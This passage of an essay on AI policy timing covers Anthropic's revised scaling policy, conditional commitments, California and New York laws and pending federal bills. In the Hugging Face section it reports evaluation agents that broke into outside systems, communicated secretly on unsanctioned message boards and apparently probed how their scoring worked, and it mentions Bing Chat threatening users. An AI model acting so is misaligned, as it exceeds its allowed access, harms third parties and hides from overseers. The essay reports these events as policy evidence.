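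The announcement fits Karnofsky's theory, but capabilities had also advanced a great deal since February, so Anthropic might have made it under the old rules too. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Milder consequences may make a company more likely to admit that it has crossed a threshold, but they don't make it easier to tell whether it has.

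### Was it a broken promise?

Many people who had taken the RSP seriously were angry. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs online forums for AI safety research, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another critic had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned but keep its promise to stop, and said people had relied on that promise when making career decisions.

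Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. But he replied that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, that a voluntary pause was never a core aim of RSPs, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. The texts partly support both sides. Anthropic had described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so critics had grounds to call it a promise. The policy also had an escape clause, but Williams and Freund found it in a footnote. The clause originally covered only an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened it to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

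Anthropic could have kept the promise until it needed the clause, then invoked the clause publicly. Karnofsky thought that nobody would have reacted in the current political climate, and that other companies would have learned that they could drop such commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change, but came to prefer that Anthropic be open about the limits rather than make a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent.

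Habryka also objects to conditional commitments as a strategy. He roughly estimates that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding went into plans built on testing and conditional commitments, when advocates could have told policymakers directly that AI was moving too fast. He thinks conditional rules then won less political support than direct ones. Karnofsky disagrees. He has seen almost no appetite for capping the size of training runs, and thinks the weak political will of recent years has hurt campaigns for an immediate pause even more than it has hurt conditional commitments.

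The laws that governments have adopted support Karnofsky's side of this argument. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models all require or expect developers to have safety frameworks resembling an RSP. However, they mostly require companies to publish and follow plans that the companies write themselves. The EU code goes further, as one commenter reminded Karnofsky, because companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, but each company still judges its own model. Nobody can know how a direct campaign for limits would have fared with the same money and people.

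### What a company's policy can show about law

In 2023 Karnofsky called governments "stickier" than companies, and in December 2024 he still expected companies to revise their commitments freely. He did not foresee that people would treat Anthropic's RSP as a hard promise that was very difficult to change. He began pushing to rewrite it in February 2025, and the rewrite took a year. The resistance came from people inside and outside the company who saw any loosening as dishonourable, not from any court or legislature. He now says he would have wanted a far less ambitious first version if he had seen revision that way himself.

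The rest of the policy was easier to change than the promise to stop. Anthropic revised it three times between October 2024 and May 2025, and had made four more revisions in under five months when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Similarly, EU lawmakers found it easier to move the AI Act's dates than to reconsider its design. Some of the resistance to changing the promise was useful, since a promise that a company can drop without embarrassment gives outsiders no protection. Karnofsky also wants some resistance to change, but he wants people to judge each change on its merits.

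A voluntary policy can show lawmakers whether a safeguard is practical and what it costs, as ASL-3 did. It can also reveal that a test gives unclear results before a legislature writes that test into a statute. But it can't show how companies would behave if their rivals had to obey the same rule. Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone was that other companies would carry on, and a law that bound them all would weaken that argument, at least within one country. The voluntary trial therefore ended before it reached the most expensive safeguards, for which a law would matter most.

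Anthropic has since asked governments for some of what it would not promise alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by its chief executive, Amodei, proposed legislation that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit the speed of AI development. A month earlier, Politico had obtained a confidential draft of the company's proposals to Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This is an if-then rule in legal form. Although the figures are precise, they describe a disaster that has not happened yet, and somebody would still have to decide from ambiguous tests whether a particular model could cause it.

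## When should a researcher push for a specific policy, and is waiting too cautious?

A researcher who decides it is too early to back a law doesn't stop other people from backing one. A commenter raised this objection soon after Flynn's 2017 post. The commenter pointed out that officials in Washington and Beijing were already taking an interest in AI, and argued that if careful people kept quiet, less careful people would write the policy. Those who spoke first would also gain influence, and could present AI to policymakers as a safety problem before policymakers came to see it as a military advantage. People would learn from small early mistakes, provided the mistakes could be reversed.

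The commenter conceded that we may not know in advance which mistakes are reversible. Influence is also useful only to someone with a good idea. Flynn didn't know whether liability for AI accidents should be strict, and he wouldn't have learned the answer by meeting a senator earlier. But the objection is stronger now than when the commenter made it, because the prediction that others would act was right. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and by 2026 an AI company was circulating its own draft of a federal law.

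By 2025, an advocate whose organisation had drafted a model bill for Congress was making the argument much less tentatively. The advocate estimated that US AI governance had three times as many researchers as advocates, and thought the ratio should be reversed. On this view, the main problem is that companies profit from releasing models early while the public bears most of the risk. People already understand this well enough, and only political effort will change it. Waiting for the technology to settle won't help, because it will probably change even faster, and a safety law that eventually goes out of date still protects people until then.

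The advocate put the cost of strict rules at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion a year for the industry. By comparison, if a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out any chance that a law makes catastrophe more likely, which is what the cautious side worries about. Ball, for example, fears that suppressing open-source models could give power to a few companies. The advocate also thought some early action had backfired, because people who sought an executive order from President Biden, instead of winning over both parties in Congress, had gained little safety and made later legislation harder to pass.

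### Is a lack of evidence a reason to wait?

Governor Gavin Newsom called for practices "rooted in science and fact" when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting does not by itself produce good evidence about AI, because companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. A record of past safety can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

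Casper and his co-authors compare calls for more evidence on AI with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, for instance, a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that an industry can abuse a demand for proof. But doctors already had strong evidence against smoking by 1965, whereas nobody had comparable evidence that AI models could cause mass casualties when Newsom made his decision. The comparison also uses only cases where the danger turned out to be real.

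Casper and colleagues' more useful point is that different kinds of rule need different amounts of evidence. A "substantive" rule limits what developers can do with their systems. A "process" rule governs how developers work, for example by making them register models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures and found that in February 2025 the United States had only one fully in place, a government institute for AI safety.

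This addresses much of the worry about premature policy. If a reporting rule uses a poor compute threshold, the main harm is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. But process rules can also be burdensome and hard to remove, like the environmental impact statements that Dickinson and Frazier criticise. And an audit becomes a substantive rule once a company has to pass it before releasing a model.

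People disagree less about process rules than the rhetoric suggests. Even Leicht supports transparency rules, and Ball supported SB 53. One supporter of SB 1047 argued in a forum discussion that it makes little sense to ask when to regulate without also asking what the rule would be. This person favoured laws on safety frameworks and liability, but thought it was too early to write specific tests into law.

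### The argument over actual bills

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) observes that people who want targeted rules on catastrophic AI risk often oppose the bills that would create them. He discusses Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who criticised SB 1047, and Kevin Frazier, who opposed New York's RAISE Act. They objected that the bills used vague terms, that state officials lacked the resources to enforce them, and that the penalties or compliance costs could hurt smaller developers. Salib complains that these criticisms would apply to almost any law, though he doesn't exactly think they are wrong.

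The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators had passed when Salib wrote applied only to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. It required them to publish a safety protocol and put in place "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion of damage. The state's attorney general could sue developers that didn't comply for $10 million to $30 million, but private citizens could not sue.

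The vague wording that Frazier disliked also makes such a law less likely to lock in a mistake. Companies choose their own safeguards, and what counts as "appropriate" can change with the technology, without a vote. Salib similarly says that broad standards have advantages while nobody knows the best precautions. But vague wording leaves companies less sure what the law requires, and a court may end up deciding.

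Salib thinks people should reject a bill like this only if they can describe a better one and have reason to expect legislators will pass it. In June 2025 he saw no prospect of Congress passing a better one. He warned that if such bills failed, the likely result was a worse law or none.

The critics have fared better since then than Salib expected, at least in California. A year after the veto, the state enacted SB 53, which Ball preferred. Supporters of SB 1047 would be less pleased, because SB 53 has no general duty to take reasonable care against disasters. But Ball had expected the better law to come from Congress, not a state. New York also enacted the RAISE Act. Salib has been right about federal legislation so far, because Congress had still passed no law on catastrophic AI risk almost 18 months after he wrote.

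### Do weak laws lead to stronger ones?

Some people who want much stricter controls support modest laws as a first step. Reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers can reveal alarming behaviour, and a standards body gives later laws an institution to build on. Politicians who have passed one AI law may find it easier to pass another, or they may feel that they have already dealt with the problem. Psychologists have studied whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, and a 1983 review of the research found mixed results.

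California seems to fit the hopeful version. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs just over a year after SB 53 became law. However, a series of alarming incidents occurred in between, and they might have led to the same proposals without SB 53.

A weak law can also block a stronger one, most directly if it is a federal law that overrides, or "preempts", state laws. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special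 weight to the department's judgement. Only Congress could fix these rules if they proved inadequate. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Like Ball, Hashim worries about lock-in, but he fears that Congress will entrench a weak rule instead of a strict one. SB 53 left California free to go further, whereas the leaked draft would have taken that freedom from every state. A weak law is a much safer first step when legislators can still add to it.

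### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. In September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described an earlier incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks and kept it quiet. This case is a better argument for mandatory incident reporting than the history of tobacco, because it concerns the kind of information regulators would need.

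The break-in meets some of the sceptics' conditions for acting. Lofgren's letter cited a lack of evidence of mass casualties, and the break-in caused none. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. By that standard, the break-in easily justifies compulsory reporting, but it is less clear that it justifies a licensing system. It partly meets Ball's 2024 test, which depended in part on whether dangerous models would be uncontrolled. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the harm was far from catastrophic.

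Ball also expected the government to act quickly once it saw the danger, and the response has been uneven. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and others in a letter asking senators for binding safety standards and independent audits. But there was little agreement on what to pass, and President Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

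The White House then moved faster than Congress. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force, and by early December the force had told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that the administration already requires approval in practice before a model's release. This gives Ball's expectation some support. But a future president could drop these arrangements as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order, so they are a poor substitute for a law.

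By early December, Congress had three main proposals, and none had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
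| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside AI companies |
| Safety requirements | No binding federal standards | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government standards |

The FRONTIER Act gives some support both for waiting and for pushing early. A June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, aimed at uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's November revision sets a minimum that states may exceed. Anyone who had rushed to back the June draft would have supported a version that safety advocates like less. But Obernolte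 has not formally joined the new version, so the improvement may have made the bill harder to pass.

Delay was also politically risky. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their own choosing after the November elections, before the new Congress met. Schiff had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress shouldn't wait, and that it had failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

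### A worked comparison of acting and waiting

A hypothetical example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a researcher can support a bill now or wait for a better one. The current bill is bad with probability *p*. It brings benefit *B* if it is good and does harm *H* if it is bad, unless legislators repair it first, which they do with probability *r*.

If the researcher waits, there is a probability *q* that the policy window closes and a rival's rule, worth *R*, takes the place of the better bill. Otherwise the researcher gets the later rule, worth *L*. So:

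Value of acting = (1 − *p*)*B* − *p*(1 − *r*)*H*

Value of waiting = (1 − *q*)*L* + *qR*

Let *p* = 0.4, *B* = 10, *H* = 20, *r* = 0.5, *L* = 6 and *R* = −5. Acting is then worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the chance that the window closes, *q*, is 30%, waiting is worth 4.2 − 1.5 = 2.7, so the researcher should wait. If *q* is 60%, waiting is worth 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, so acting is better. The two options are worth the same when *q* is about 0.36.

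Making the law easier to repair has a large effect. If *r* rises to 0.8, acting is worth 4.4, and waiting is better only if the window has less than about a 15% chance of closing. The rival's rule also matters a lot. If the alternative is no rule, worth 0, instead of the rival's rule, worth −5, then with the original *r* the researcher should wait unless the window is more than two-thirds likely to close. Many arguments about timing may really be arguments about what would happen if the researcher waited and the window closed.

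The model assigns no value to a repaired law, though legislators might turn it into a good one, or to what they learn from an early law. It has no separate term for harm that AI does while the researcher waits. It also assumes the researcher's decision determines whether the bill passes, when one person usually shifts the odds only slightly. And it treats *p* and *r* as independent, although people who know too little to write a good rule will probably also be slow to notice a bad one.

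### Before backing a bill

A researcher could start by asking what others will do anyway. When many organisations already support a bill, one more signature adds little, but few people may be able to tell its drafters that a test doesn't measure what they think it does. Correcting that mistake makes a bad law less likely, so it is worth doing even for someone who doubts that the law should pass. It is worth doing now for the SAFE AI Act, because its sponsors asked for feedback when they published their outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

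A researcher should next check what the bill would displace. A clause that overrides state laws may matter more than the bill's safety requirements. The bill may also use up a sponsor's time or one party's goodwill, as the advocate thought Biden's order had done.

The researcher should also ask who could repair the law and how easily. An expiry date forces legislators to return to it, but they may not use the occasion well. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The federal ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An expiry date can therefore fail to remove a questionable law, or end one that its supporters still value. Expiry dates seem more useful for clauses that restrict other lawmakers, such as the one that the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would impose on states for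 three years, because the states regain their powers if Congress does nothing.

Scheduled reviews are a milder option. Freitas-Groff found that inattention best explained why policies last so long, which suggests that bringing a law back to legislators' attention would help, though he did not test review clauses. A review achieves little if nobody collects evidence on how the law is working, so it fits well with the reporting rules that Casper and colleagues recommend.

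Legislators can also let an agency update the technical details, as the AI Act does with its compute threshold. The advocate's model bill went further and proposed an office dedicated to keeping thresholds current. This is the quickest way to fix a rule, but an agency can weaken a rule as easily as strengthen it, and Karnofsky has warned that the power to do so is hard to take back.

Details left for later may also not be finished in time, as happened with the standards for the AI Act's high-risk rules. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given how fast AI is advancing. In the meantime, the draft would at least give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a dangerous model almost immediately.
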